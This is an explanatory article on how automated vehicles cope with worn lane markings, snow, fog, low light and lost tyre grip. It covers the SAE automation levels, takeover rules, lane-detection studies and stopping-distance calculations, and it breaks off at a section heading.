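# Automated driving on worn roads, in bad weather and in low light, and when a human must take over

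## How automated vehicles sense the road, and who is responsible when they cannot

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. The simpler systems on sale keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front while a person watches. The most capable carry passengers through parts of some cities with nobody in the driver's seat. All of them depend on measuring the road and whatever is on it, and the measurements get worse when lane markings fade, when water or snow covers the surface, when fog or dust fills the air, or when the light is very weak or shines straight into a camera. Who should respond then depends on the system. In many cars, a person should already be watching the road. In a few, the car must ask a person who was not watching to take over, while a robotaxi has no driver who could do so.

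### One second of driving

A car at 110 km/h travels about 31 metres in a second, and in that time an automated driving system repeats the same cycle of work many times.

The cycle starts with measurement. A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches it. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to measure the distance to the surfaces they hit. A radar uses radio waves to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching or receding. Not every car has all three sensors.

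Software then turns the measurements into a description of the scene. It picks out lane lines, kerbs, vehicles, people and debris, and estimates where each one is and how it is moving. If the car has several kinds of sensor, the software combines their readings into one estimate, which engineers call sensor fusion. The system also has to work out where the car is. Satellite positioning gives a rough location, and many systems, especially driverless ones, refine it by matching the sensor readings against a detailed stored map. A car with such a map may still have a good estimate of where the lane runs after the paint has worn away, if its sensors can find other features to match against the map.

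The system then predicts what other road users will do. A lorry with its left indicator on will probably move left, and a pedestrian at the kerb may step out. A planner chooses a path and a speed to suit those predictions, and a controller converts the path and speed into steering, braking and power. Developers divide these steps differently, and some train a single neural network to do several at once. Either way, safe steering depends on an accurate description of the road. If fog hides a stopped car from the sensors, the planner may choose a path that runs into the car, and the controller will follow it.

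### Who drives, and who steps in

Regulators and carmakers mostly describe the division of work between person and machine with a scale from J3016, a standard published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides the "dynamic driving task" into six activities: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings and preparing to respond; carrying out the response; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle noticeable with lamps, horn and signals. Choosing a destination is not part of the task. The first five activities follow the cycle of sensing and control fairly closely. The sixth is easy to overlook, but it makes turning on the lamps in fog part of the driving task.

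A system's operating conditions (SAE's "operational design domain", or ODD) are the roads, places, speeds, times of day and weather its makers designed it for. They can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a system for slow motorway traffic in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

The limits of these conditions are not always clear. Weather and lane lines can change within seconds, and SAE International does not count every brief change as leaving these conditions. In one of its examples, a system that needs clear lane lines meets a short stretch without them and continues for a while using a map, its other sensors or the vehicle ahead. Later, the lines disappear for longer and the system signals to the person in the seat to take over. The system itself has to distinguish between the two cases, so safety depends a good deal on whether it does so correctly.

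The levels depend on who does the driving task and who responds when the system fails or leaves its operating conditions. The response can mean continuing to drive manually or bringing the vehicle safely to a stable, stationary state, which SAE calls a "minimal risk condition".

| SAE level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
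| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2: driver assistance | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3: conditional automation | Does the whole driving task within its operating conditions | System | Person in the seat, after a takeover request |
| 4: driverless operation | Does the whole driving task within its operating conditions | System | System |
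| 5 | Does the whole driving task wherever a person could | System | System |

SAE's 2021 names are slightly different, with Level 1 called "driver assistance" and Level 2 called "partial driving automation". Automatic emergency braking does not raise a car above Level 0, because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's job.

The 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* rewords the one-line descriptions of the automation levels. Level 4 is now automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk", and Level 5 extends this to all conditions in which humans can drive. A Level 5 car would therefore not be required to drive through a blizzard that human drivers could not handle.

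The role of the person in the driver's seat changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver supervises by watching both the road and the system, and steps in without waiting for an alert. A Level 3 user only has to be receptive, which SAE International compares to noticing a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having been watching it.

A Level 4 car, unlike a Level 3 car, is guaranteed to be able to bring itself to safety. Some Level 3 cars may be able to pull onto the shoulder by themselves, but they are still Level 3 because this depends on the road. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, gives the example of a failure on a bridge that has no shoulder.

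*Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, distinguishes between trips on which a person must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" and trips on which they must do so "in order to reach your destination". A claim that people will "have to" drive could mean either. Someone who sleeps through the second kind of prompt may arrive late or be stranded overnight, but the car has not relied on them to prevent a crash. A car can therefore be Level 4 even if its owner must drive to finish a trip in snow.

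An SAE level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 on its owner's street. A crash count for a model of car therefore means little without knowing which features were switched on. The level also describes the role a person is supposed to play, so a driver who neglects the road is still the driver. A higher level does not show that a system drives well, since SAE states in the 2026 edition that the document is not a safety standard.

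SAE's early summary of the levels, *automated driving*, calls them "technical rather than legal", but governments can still attach liability to them, and China has begun to. *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, from City News Service, reports that under the country's new mandatory standards, carmakers will bear some legal responsibility for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The article also describes an October 2025 crash in Jiangxi Province that killed a family of three. A Changan car with driver assistance switched on failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer and ran into it. The system was Level 2, so the driver was responsible for watching the road, but the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes.

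### A fog bank at dusk

Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway at dusk reaches a fog bank in which objects become visible at about 60 metres. The car covers that distance in about two seconds.

If the car is a Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver is responsible for what happens next, because the system is driver assistance despite its name. The driver should have seen the fog coming, slowed down and been ready to steer, whether or not the car gave an alert. The system may not have failed under SAE's 2021 definition of a system failure, which excludes temporary lapses in a Level 2 feature caused by the limits of its design.

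In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asks about nine crashes in reduced visibility, a term that covers glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA writes that the circumstances indicate the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system's ability to detect hazards, or that they were responsible for intervening. It alleges that the system fails to detect its degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA is still investigating and has not reached a finding. Its concern is reasonable, because Tesla has relied on cameras alone since 2021, and a driver who sees fog through the windscreen will find it much harder to judge how much the fog impairs them.

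A person using a Level 3 motorway system may be reading, so the system is responsible for detecting fog. The table of roles in J3016, which *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, requires the system to determine whether its limits "are about to be exceeded", issue a timely takeover request, and disengage an appropriate time afterwards. Under the 2021 definitions, the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request.

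At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in five seconds, two and a half times the visibility in this fog. The system therefore has to detect the fog bank before the car enters it, brake early, or operate for a while in conditions it was not designed for. If nobody responds, the vehicle may stop in its lane, which is dangerous on a foggy motorway. SAE calls such a stop a "failure mitigation strategy" and distinguishes it from the safe stop that a Level 4 system must be able to achieve.

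Few people have faced this situation, partly because carmakers kept Level 3 systems slow. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which in 2023 became the first such system approved in the United States, was limited to about 40 mph and to certain roads, according to UA.News' *Mercedes to focus on Level 2 and Level 4 systems*. At 40 mph, a car covers 60 metres in a little over three seconds instead of two. Mercedes has since turned to Level 2 systems in the United States, and its technology chief expects Level 4 in its production cars only after 2030.

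A Waymo robotaxi has no one to hand control to. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, describes the people inside as passengers, not backup drivers, and notes that a Level 4 service can be limited by place, type of road and weather. If the car's operating conditions include fog, it should slow down and carry on when it meets fog; otherwise it must reach a safe stop by itself.

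SAE International does not specify how the car must make that stop. The car may halt in its path, leave the traffic lanes first, or drive back to its depot, possibly at reduced speed. A person elsewhere can give remote assistance, for instance by confirming from the camera images that the object in the lane is an empty bag, but does not steer. The operator can also keep its cars off the motorway when the forecast is bad.

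### Three kinds of failure

The fog bank illustrates a problem with seeing, which is only part of the trouble an automated driving system can have. On real roads it can get into difficulty in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

An automated vehicle may sense less of the road even when nothing is broken. Its cameras may be working, but the scene in front of them has lost its contrast or the lane line has worn off. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA distinguishes conditions that a vehicle can often overcome, such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlamps, from those it cannot, such as airborne dust. Adding another kind of sensor can help to the extent that it works in the conditions that impair the first.

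Road conditions can also limit how well the vehicle brakes and steers. Ice and standing water reduce the force that the tyres can exert on the road, and a pothole can damage a wheel. Even if the sensors report every object correctly, the planner may then plan a stop that the vehicle cannot make. Mechanical faults have a similar effect. SAE gives the example of a faulty brake caliper that pulls the car to the left. At Level 2, the driver notices the drift and corrects it, or switches the system off. At Level 4, the system has to recognise the drift, correct for it and continue in a restricted mode until it reaches a safe stop. A sharper camera does not help with a faulty caliper, and it helps little with ice unless software can infer from the image how slippery the surface is.

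The most difficult case is a system that loses sensing or grip without detecting the loss. It will keep its speed instead of slowing down, issuing a takeover request or stopping, and none of the protections at Levels 3 and 4 will start. At Level 2, an attentive driver provides a second check. At Level 3, the person in the seat may have no reason to look up until the system issues a takeover request, and passengers in a robotaxi have no part in the driving.

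A failed sensor is easier to detect than a camera obscured by fog, because it often sends no data, or data that make no sense. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 car with a failed radar sensor, which issues a request for the driver to take over and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. A camera in fog still delivers images at the normal rate, but they contain less information. An image with no visible obstacle can come from an empty road or from one with a stopped lorry 80 metres ahead.

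## Faded, hidden and misleading lane markings

Painted lines are among the simplest things an automated vehicle has to recognise. Most driver assistance systems use a camera behind the windscreen to locate the lines and keep the car between them. Driverless vehicles use the lines too, but they usually also have lidar and a detailed map, so a lane-keeping test in a family car is weak evidence of how well a robotaxi would perform.

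A camera can fail to identify lane lines for four reasons, and the remedies differ. Tyres and snowploughs wear away the paint, and repainting fixes this. Water or glare can hide a line that is in good condition, and on a wet road the texture of the marking matters a great deal. Snow or mud can cover the line completely, in which case better paint does not help. A camera may also mistake other long, thin shapes for the edge of the lane, such as sealed cracks, repair seams, shadows, guard rails and the remains of old lines.

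### How a camera finds a lane

Researchers still use the older method of lane detection because they can inspect every step. Software converts the picture to shades of grey, blurs it slightly to remove specks, and searches for sharp changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, such as those at the edges of a lane line, where dark asphalt meets pale paint. It keeps only the changes that exceed a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the software misses the line, and if it is too low, the software also keeps cracks and shadows.

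The software then fits a curve through the points that remain. A common choice is a cubic:

y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³

Here x is the distance ahead of the car and y is how far the line lies to one side. The first coefficient, c₀, is the sideways distance to the line at the car, c₁ gives the angle between the car and the line, and the last two describe the bend. Small errors grow with distance, so if the angle is wrong by half a degree, the curve is off by about 9 cm at 10 metres and 44 cm at 50 metres.

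Newer systems use a neural network trained on pictures with the lane lines already labelled. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these detectors into five families. Some classify every pixel as line or background, some find scattered points and join them up, and some start from ready-made candidate lines and adjust the best ones. Others work through the picture row by row, choosing the likeliest position in each, or output the coefficients of the curve directly. A network can use clues that an edge filter ignores, such as the usual width of a lane, so it can often place a line that is barely visible but may also place one that does not exist.

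The last step is tracking. The system uses how far the car has moved and turned since the previous picture to predict where each line should now appear, then combines the prediction with the new measurement. This carries the estimate across the gaps in broken lines and across short stretches of missing paint. A common American pattern has a 10-foot stripe and a 30-foot gap, so a car at 110 km/h passes about two and a half stripes a second. Tracking cannot bridge long gaps, because the error builds up until the camera detects the line again.

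### A bright line, a worn line and a wet night

What the camera needs first is contrast, the difference in brightness between the line and the pavement next to it. Engineers often use this definition:

contrast = (brightness of line − brightness of pavement) ÷ brightness of pavement

A contrast of 0 means the line is as bright as the road, and a contrast of 1 means it is twice as bright.

At night, most of the light on a lane marking comes from the car's own headlamps, and plain paint would scatter most of it away from the car. Road crews therefore embed glass or ceramic beads in the marking to send light back towards its source. Retroreflectivity measures how strongly a marking does this, in millicandelas per square metre per lux (mcd/m²/lx). The standard measurement simulates a driver looking at a spot 30 metres ahead, with eyes 1.2 metres and headlamps 0.65 metres above the road (Shaon,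 Orlova and Jackson, 2024, *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*). A windscreen camera sits close to the driver's eyes, which probably helps explain why a measure designed for human drivers is also useful for cameras at night.

*Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques* (Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from RWTH Aachen University on nine 100-metre stretches of German motorway. The researchers drove a test car with a camera and a lidar over each stretch four times: on a dry day, a moist day, a dry night and a wet night with light rain. They then labelled the lines in the images by hand, between 10 and 30 metres ahead of the camera, and calculated how clearly each one stood out.

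If the asphalt has a brightness of 10 in the night-time picture, the brightest white line on the motorway would have a brightness of about 93, because its contrast on the dry night was 8.3. This line, with a retroreflectivity of 531, can represent a fresh one, although traffic had already worn down its texture. A dull white line with a retroreflectivity of 38 can represent a worn one. Its contrast was 2.0, so its brightness would be 30, much lower than the fresh line's but still three times the road's.

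Rain lowers the contrast of lane markings because a film of water over the beads stops them from reflecting light back properly. On the wet night, the worn line's contrast fell to 0.6, which means a brightness of 16 if the asphalt is again 10. The bright line's contrast fell to 2.8, which means a brightness of 38. A good flat line in the rain was therefore only slightly clearer than a worn one in the dry.

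Contrast alone does not settle whether software will find the line, since other things in the picture have edges too. Biermeier and colleagues also calculated an edge score:

edge score = T(keep) ÷ T(discard)

T(keep) is the threshold at which 80 per cent of the line's edge pixels are kept, and T(discard) is the threshold that removes 99 per cent of all other edge pixels. If the score is above 1, a single threshold can meet both targets. If it is below 1, the software must either lose more of the line or keep more of the other pixels.

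| White line at night | Retroreflectivity (mcd/m²/lx) | Contrast, dry | Contrast, wet | Edge score, dry | Edge score, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, flat | 531 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 39.0 | 2.7 |
| Dull, flat | 38 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.7 |
| Textured | 265 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 30.4 | 8.5 |

Every white line on the motorway, including the two dullest, scored well above 1 by day and on the dry night. On the wet night, only two of the six flat lines did. One of the other four had a retroreflectivity of 374, so a line can be excellent when dry and still disappear in the rain. All eight textured lines stayed above 1, even those with retroreflectivities of 59 and 67, because water drains off a rough surface and some of the beads can still reflect light.

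The temporary yellow lines at roadworks did worst. All four scored below 1 on the wet night, and one also scored below 1 on the dry night. A lidar can pick out a line because the beads reflect its laser pulses strongly, but the average lidar contrast of the flat white lines also fell, from 3.2 on the dry night to 0.7 on the wet night.

Retroreflectivity predicted camera contrast well at night, accounting for 76 to 91 per cent of the variation among the white lines. The standard daytime measurement, which uses diffuse light, did not predict camera contrast reliably. Flat lines with more contrast by the road engineers' instrument even had less in the camera's pictures. An authority that inspects its lines by day with the usual equipment would therefore learn little about how well they show up on camera.

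Fourteen white lines on one motorway are a small sample, and 30 metres is only about one second of driving at 110 km/h. A line that passes this test close to the car could still be too faint at 80 metres.

### Production cars on ordinary paint

Shaon and colleagues, working for Connecticut's transport department, studied lane detection in cars that people can buy. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, drove eight models over a few hundred miles of public road and filmed their instrument panels, where a symbol shows whether the car has detected the lines. The researchers measured the paint separately with an instrument mounted on another vehicle.

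A contractor failed to finish the repainting, the videos were often hard to read, and the satellite positioning kept dropping out. The researchers could compare only five of the cars, and even for those they discarded about a third of the observations.

In the remaining observations, the cars failed to detect the left-hand line between 0.9 and 9.2 per cent of the time, depending on the car. The cars covered different roads at different times, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The researchers also excluded the very wide lanes at merges and exits, where the cars often lost the line. The cars usually detected lines with a retroreflectivity between 50 and 100, and lines only 3 inches (7.6 cm) wide. Shaon and colleagues conclude that detection had no apparent relationship with retroreflectivity, width, colour or contrast.

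That is limited evidence, because only one site, just under five miles of Route 12, allowed a proper comparison before and after repainting, with one car by day and another by night. The new paint raised retroreflectivity from 50–100 to 150–200 on the centre line and 250–300 on the edge line. Misses on the left fell from 114 to 49 per thousand observations for the daytime car and from 91 to 36 for the night-time car.

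Those numbers suggest a benefit from fresh paint, but one run before repainting and one after are too few to separate the effect of paint from variation between runs. On another road, the car used at night on Route 12 made two daytime runs before any repainting, and its misses on the left rose from 61 per thousand in June to 161 in August. The study is decent evidence that current cars can follow dull lines much of the time, but poor evidence that brighter lines would not help them.

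Researchers at Texas A&M had studied the question under more controlled conditions. Their work for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program, which the American states run together, aimed to find the properties that make a marking reliable for machines without making it worse for people, according to Roads & Bridges' *A clear line of sight*. They fitted two vehicles with cameras from Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems, and drove past markings of varying quality in eight combinations of light and moisture. They judged each line by the confidence rating that the camera's software gave it. Shaon and colleagues report that markings needed adequate contrast with the adjacent pavement to get consistently high ratings. In a follow-up, 6-inch lines did better than 4-inch lines on wet roads by day.

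Later, larger tests for Minnesota complicate the advice on width. For *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) ran tests on a closed track, on public roads in Texas and in 37 areas around Minneapolis. They used a newer Mobileye camera and four 2022-model cars: a Ford Explorer, a Tesla Model Y and two Toyotas. On the track, the 6-inch lines did about as well as the 4-inch ones at night and, to the researchers' surprise, worse by day. On the road, the camera tracked both widths to about the same distance ahead. Pike and colleagues still recommend 6-inch lines as a margin for bad conditions and ageing paint, which may be sensible, but these results give it little support.

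Lines with higher retroreflectivity were generally easier to detect on the track, and on the Minneapolis roads the camera followed brighter lines further ahead. Longer stripes or shorter gaps also helped. At the Minnesota test area, the camera followed lines further at night than by day. On the Aachen motorway, the average contrast of the flat white lines was 0.7 on the dry day and 5.0 on the dry night, because headlamps light up the beads and leave the asphalt dark.

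The four cars sometimes lost the lines where the paint was poor, but most of their errors happened at turning lanes and slip roads, where the edge line swings away or stops. Cars drifted towards the opening and in some cases drove into it. A dotted line across the mouth of an exit made a statistically significant improvement, but at left-turn lanes it made no measurable difference. At large junctions, cars going straight on would try to follow the dotted lines meant for turning traffic.

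These results don't give a single threshold at which detection fails, because thresholds depend on the camera, the distance and what counts as success, which vary between tests. The earlier studies that Shaon and colleagues collected put the minimum retroreflectivity for cameras at 70, 100 or 150 on a dry night and at 20 or 35 on a wet one. They also suggest that the line should be three times as bright as the pavement in general and five times at night. The dull Aachen line was about three times as bright as the pavement on the dry night, so it would fall short of the night-time ratio even though its edges were easy to separate from everything else.

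### Shapes that pass for lines

A missing line at least leaves a gap in the data, so the system can keep using its last estimate, use the line on the other side, or alert the driver. A false line gives it a definite but wrong position to steer by.

In Connecticut, one car's display showed a left-hand line on a stretch with no paint, apparently because the camera had picked up a pavement joint. On another stretch, a raised kerb with grass behind it produced the same result. When a double yellow line changed to a dashed white one, a car lost the line and took up to three seconds to detect it again, enough time to travel about 67 metres at 50 mph.

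False edges vary with the light. On one stretch of the Aachen motorway, a patch of new asphalt created strong false edges by day but was not visible in the pictures taken at night. On the wet night, the reflection of a traffic sign in the road surface created false edges instead, which a test drive on a dry afternoon could not have revealed.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure this weakness by building 94 road scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and adding 14 types of disturbance, including shadows, reflections and tyre marks, at five levels of severity. In the altered scenes, the accuracy of lane detectors trained on 40,000 clean images fell by 5.27 per cent on average. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely detected lines, fell by 10.49 per cent. Shadows reduced accuracy the most, by up to 7.20 per cent.

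Errors in individual scenes can cause crashes even when the averages seem tolerable. Zhang and colleagues let two complete driving systems, including the open-source driver assistance system openpilot, steer through the simulated scenes, and the systems made wrong decisions that led to simulated crashes. Extra training on difficult examples improved the lane detectors by 4.23 per cent, recovering some of the loss. The benchmark cannot be used to estimate how often real cars meet harmful shadows, because the scenes were chosen to be hard and the shadows were computer-generated.

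### When snow covers the road

Snow on the ground can hide lane markings completely, even after the sky has cleared. Few training datasets include snow-covered roads, so Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025), in *SnowyLane*, used the CARLA simulator to generate 80,000 frames of German country roads, 20,000 in summer and 60,000 under three depths of snow. The lines are still visible at the lightest depth, but the deepest snow covers both the lines and the asphalt.

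Three existing lane detectors were trained on the summer frames only. In summer they placed 92, 92 and 82 per cent of points correctly in the image. Under the heaviest snow they placed 4, 4 and 62 per cent correctly.

The researchers think that the detector that held up in snow had learned the road layout in summer and kept predicting it, rather than detecting the lanes through the snow. Every road in the collection had two lanes of a fixed width, so the prediction was often right. On a road with a third lane or a lay-by, the same prediction could put the car in the wrong place, and the image would contain nothing to correct the error.

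Training on winter frames raised the two weak detectors' scores to about 75 per cent in the heaviest snow. Those scores overstate the improvement because they measure positions in a two-dimensional image. When positions were measured in three dimensions, no detector scored above 29 per cent. Gamerdinger and colleagues still rate most of the results as safe, using a metric that takes speed into account, but their simulated car was travelling at 50 km/h and needed lane positions for only a short stretch of road ahead.

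### What else can mark the lane

Country roads in Germany have white posts along both sides, and Gamerdinger and colleagues used these as a substitute for paint. The posts stand 1 metre high and half a metre outside the edge line. Software detects them, joins them with a smooth curve and shifts the curve half a metre inwards. It can also count the lanes:

number of lanes = (distance between left and right posts − 1 m) ÷ lane width

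With posts 8 metres apart and lanes 3.5 metres wide, the answer is two.

One lidar-based detector located posts with a three-dimensional accuracy of 74 per cent in the heaviest snow, although it had trained only on summer scenes, presumably because snow does not much alter a post's shape. After the same training, two of the camera-based detectors found no posts at all, because they had learned to recognise white posts against green fields and the fields were now white. Even with a lidar, the method works only over a short distance. The posts are about 30 metres apart, so often only one more was within range, and extending the curve more than 10 metres past the last post led to large errors. Many roads have no posts, and where there are posts, a snowplough can bury them.

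A stored map is the most important substitute for lane markings in driverless vehicles because it does not depend on paint, but the car has to know precisely where it is on the map. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, and an error of half a metre uses up most of that. The car needs fixed features such as walls, poles, signs and kerbs to refine its satellite position, and open country may have few of them. Snow buries the low ones, and banks of ploughed snow add shapes that the map does not contain.

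Maps also go out of date, most obviously where a road crew has moved the lanes. Roadworks are particularly difficult on a wet night because the map shows the old lanes, the remains of the old lines may still be visible, and the temporary yellow lines did worst on the Aachen motorway.

Kerbs do not fade, and a lidar can measure their solid edges directly. However, they are found mostly in towns, and they stop at driveways and junctions. A kerb may also be on the far side of a row of parking spaces, which makes it a poor guide to the lane.

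The system can follow the vehicle in front instead of the lane markings, which works quite well in dense, slow traffic. But if that vehicle takes an exit or drifts over the edge of the road, the follower may do the same, and on an empty road there is no vehicle to follow. In snow, the tyre tracks of earlier vehicles may not line up with the lanes. Staying in the tracks may still be safer, because a car that uses an accurate map to keep exactly to the buried lanes could end up halfway into the path that everyone else is using.

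### What road authorities have to provide

Rules on lane markings were originally based on human eyesight. The research behind the American minimum for retroreflectivity aimed to meet drivers' needs at night (Debaillon, Carlson and colleagues, 2007, *Updates to Research on Recommended Minimum Levels for Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity*). *Pavement markings to support automated vehicles* (2025), from Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT), notes that the style and pattern of markings come largely from research on human vision.

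The current US manual on traffic signs and markings, in effect since January 2024, requires a minimum retroreflectivity of 50 mcd/m²/lx in dry conditions on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Going by the Aachen results, a camera should easily detect a white line at that level at close range on a dry night, but the line could still fail in rain, as a flat line more than seven times as bright did.

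The Federal Highway Administration, which publishes the manual, proposed in a 2020 draft that lines be at least 6 inches wide on motorways, their ramps and other roads with limits above 40 mph. The 2024 edition sets a standard width of 4 to 6 inches for most public roads. Connecticut commissioned its study partly to check the draft's proposals, several of which were based on only a few studies. The state also worried about the expense if carmakers came to rely on authorities keeping their roads pristine. Pike and colleagues advise Minnesota to go beyond the federal minimum and maintain the lines on all its roads, including those the rule does not cover.

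The European technical standard for road markings, EN 1436, defines how to measure a marking by day and by night and sorts markings into performance classes, with separate classes for wet surfaces. Each country decides which class a road needs. Directive 2019/1936, which amended the EU's directive on road infrastructure safety, requires member states to pay attention to whether driver assistance systems, as well as people, can read markings and signs, but it does not set a minimum retroreflectivity. Biermeier and colleagues want quality standards for markings to allow for different weather, since good results in one condition did not carry over to another.

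A minimum standard for lane markings is useful only if someone checks that the markings meet it. Brinster, Hodaei and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LiDAR Intensity to Evaluate Roadway Pavement Marking Retroreflectivity*, call night-time retroreflectivity one of the hardest properties for agencies to monitor and maintain, especially in cold climates. New paint usually peaks within about 100 days and then declines, and a winter of ploughing can change the markings between two inspections. Lidar might make the checks easier. On the dry Aachen motorway, lidar signal strength followed retroreflectivity very closely for flat lines and moderately well for textured ones, so vehicles that already carry lidar could in principle survey the paint as they drive.

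### Does poor paint block self-driving?

At a Los Angeles Auto Show press event in late 2015, Lex Kerssemakers, then head of Volvo's North American business, complained that the company's semi-autonomous prototype could not find the lane markings. He urged the city's mayor to paint the roads, Reuters reported in March 2016. It was a common view at the time that poorly maintained roads were holding self-driving cars back.

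Camera-based lane-keeping depends on lane markings, and it fails more often on wet nights and where lines stop or split. However, the paint does not have to be very good. The Connecticut cars mostly managed with lines close to the American minimum, and the systems in Minnesota were able to operate in all 37 test areas, though they sometimes lost the lines. With driver assistance, an attentive driver can steer through a gap in the markings. A gap matters more in conditional automation, because someone who is reading may have to take over.

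The complaint is much weaker when applied to driverless vehicles. None of these road tests used a driverless vehicle, so they cannot show how much paint one needs. But a vehicle that can locate itself on a good map does not lose its lane just because the line has faded, so worn paint alone is a poor reason to think it needs a human driver. Lines matter most to such a vehicle where the map is wrong. A city with a limited budget for helping driverless cars would therefore probably do better to buy brighter, textured temporary lines for roadworks, and to remove the old lines more thoroughly, than to repaint streets that are already on the map.

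## Potholes, standing water and lost grip

A car with a good map can stay in its lane even where the lane markings have worn away. But the map does not show how hard the car can brake there today, or whether there is a pothole or a foot of water in the next 50 metres.

### How far a car needs to stop

A car brakes and steers through four patches of rubber, each roughly the size of a hand. The friction coefficient, written μ, is the largest braking or cornering force a tyre can produce, divided by the load on it. It is roughly 0.7 on dry asphalt, 0.4 on wet asphalt and 0.2 on packed snow, but the real value depends on the tyres, the temperature and the road's texture.

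A car that brakes as hard as the surface allows loses speed at a rate of μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Its stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

Here v is the speed in metres per second and t is the time before the brakes act. Weight does not appear in the formula, because a heavier car also presses its tyres harder onto the road. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

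A planner has to solve the problem the other way round. It starts from the length of clear road that the sensors can see, d, and works out the highest speed from which the car could stop within it:

v = μg × (√(t² + 2d/(μg)) − t)

The speeds in this table assume a reaction time of half a second.

| Surface | μ | Braking distance from 100 km/h | Highest safe speed, 100 m of clear sight | Highest safe speed, 60 m of clear sight |
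|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 56 m | 122 km/h | 92 km/h |
| Wet asphalt | 0.4 | 98 m | 94 km/h | 71 km/h |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 197 m | 68 km/h | 52 km/h |

The last column matches the fog bank described earlier, which the car entered at 110 km/h, too fast even for a dry road.

Misjudging the friction coefficient μ is as dangerous as misjudging the distance to an obstacle. Suppose a planner assumes dry asphalt and brakes from 100 km/h to stop just short of an obstacle. If the road is wet, the car will still be travelling at about 65 km/h when it reaches the obstacle, and on snow at about 85 km/h.

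A computer's faster reactions help less on a slippery road than on a dry one. With the same 100 metres of clear sight, a person who needs 1.5 seconds to react could safely drive at about 101 km/h on dry asphalt, and the computer could safely drive about 20 km/h faster. On snow, the difference is only about 6 km/h, because braking accounts for nearly all of the stopping distance.

American road law has long included a version of this calculation. Under the "assured clear distance ahead" rule, drivers must go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. Some states, including Ohio and Michigan, have made the rule a statute, and courts in others apply it as part of ordinary care, with varying exceptions for sudden emergencies. Many drivers break it every night on unlit roads. An automated system could follow it much more strictly, but only if it can estimate both sight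 distance and grip reasonably well.

Bends make the problem harder, because steering and braking draw on the same grip:

√(braking² + cornering²) ≤ μg

Both terms on the left are accelerations, and the cornering term equals v²/r, where r is the bend's radius. On a snowy bend with a radius of 100 metres, a car starts to slide at about 50 km/h even without braking. At 45 km/h, cornering uses 80 per cent of the available grip and leaves 60 per cent of full braking (the two do not add up to 100 because the forces act at right angles). A driver who sees a stopped car halfway round the bend and brakes fully will leave the lane.

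### Measuring grip before it runs out

Cars have no sensor that reads μ directly. The usual method infers it from wheel slip, the difference between the speed of the car and the speed of the tread:

slip = (vehicle speed − wheel speed) ÷ vehicle speed

Under light braking, a tyre slips only slightly, and the braking force rises with slip in much the same way on wet and dry roads. The difference appears only near the tyre's limit, where the force stops rising and the slip increases quickly. Gentle driving therefore gives only a lower bound on the friction coefficient, μ. If a car brakes at 1 m/s² without sliding, μ is at least 0.1, which is also true of most icy roads. To detect that μ is only 0.2 on snow, the car has to brake at around 2 m/s² and sense the wheels beginning to slide.

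Other estimators use the build-up of sideways force in the tyres, or the difference between the car's expected and actual turning rates. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *VLM-CASE* that all such methods become accurate once the tyres are working hard enough, but identify only the surface the car is already driving on. By the time such a method detects snow, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 197 metres to stop.

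A camera can view the road further ahead, and software can sort the surface into classes such as dry, wet and snowy, or estimate μ directly from the image. Snow is easy to recognise, but a thin layer of ice can look like damp asphalt. Grip also varies widely within a single class. Some researchers combine the camera's estimate with the one from the tyres so the system adjusts faster when the surface changes.

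Weather data can justify a lower speed before the car reaches any ice, but they usually describe a whole district, and the one frozen patch may be on a shaded bridge. Reports from other vehicles are more precise. A car that has just triggered its anti-lock brakes has measured how much grip the road offers, and it can send the location to the cars behind. That report goes out of date when a gritting lorry passes or the sun comes out, and the other car may have better tyres. The first car to reach the ice gets no report. A sensible system would use forecasts and cameras to make a cautious initial estimate of grip, and correct it whenever it can measure grip at the tyres.

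### A margin that changes with the surface

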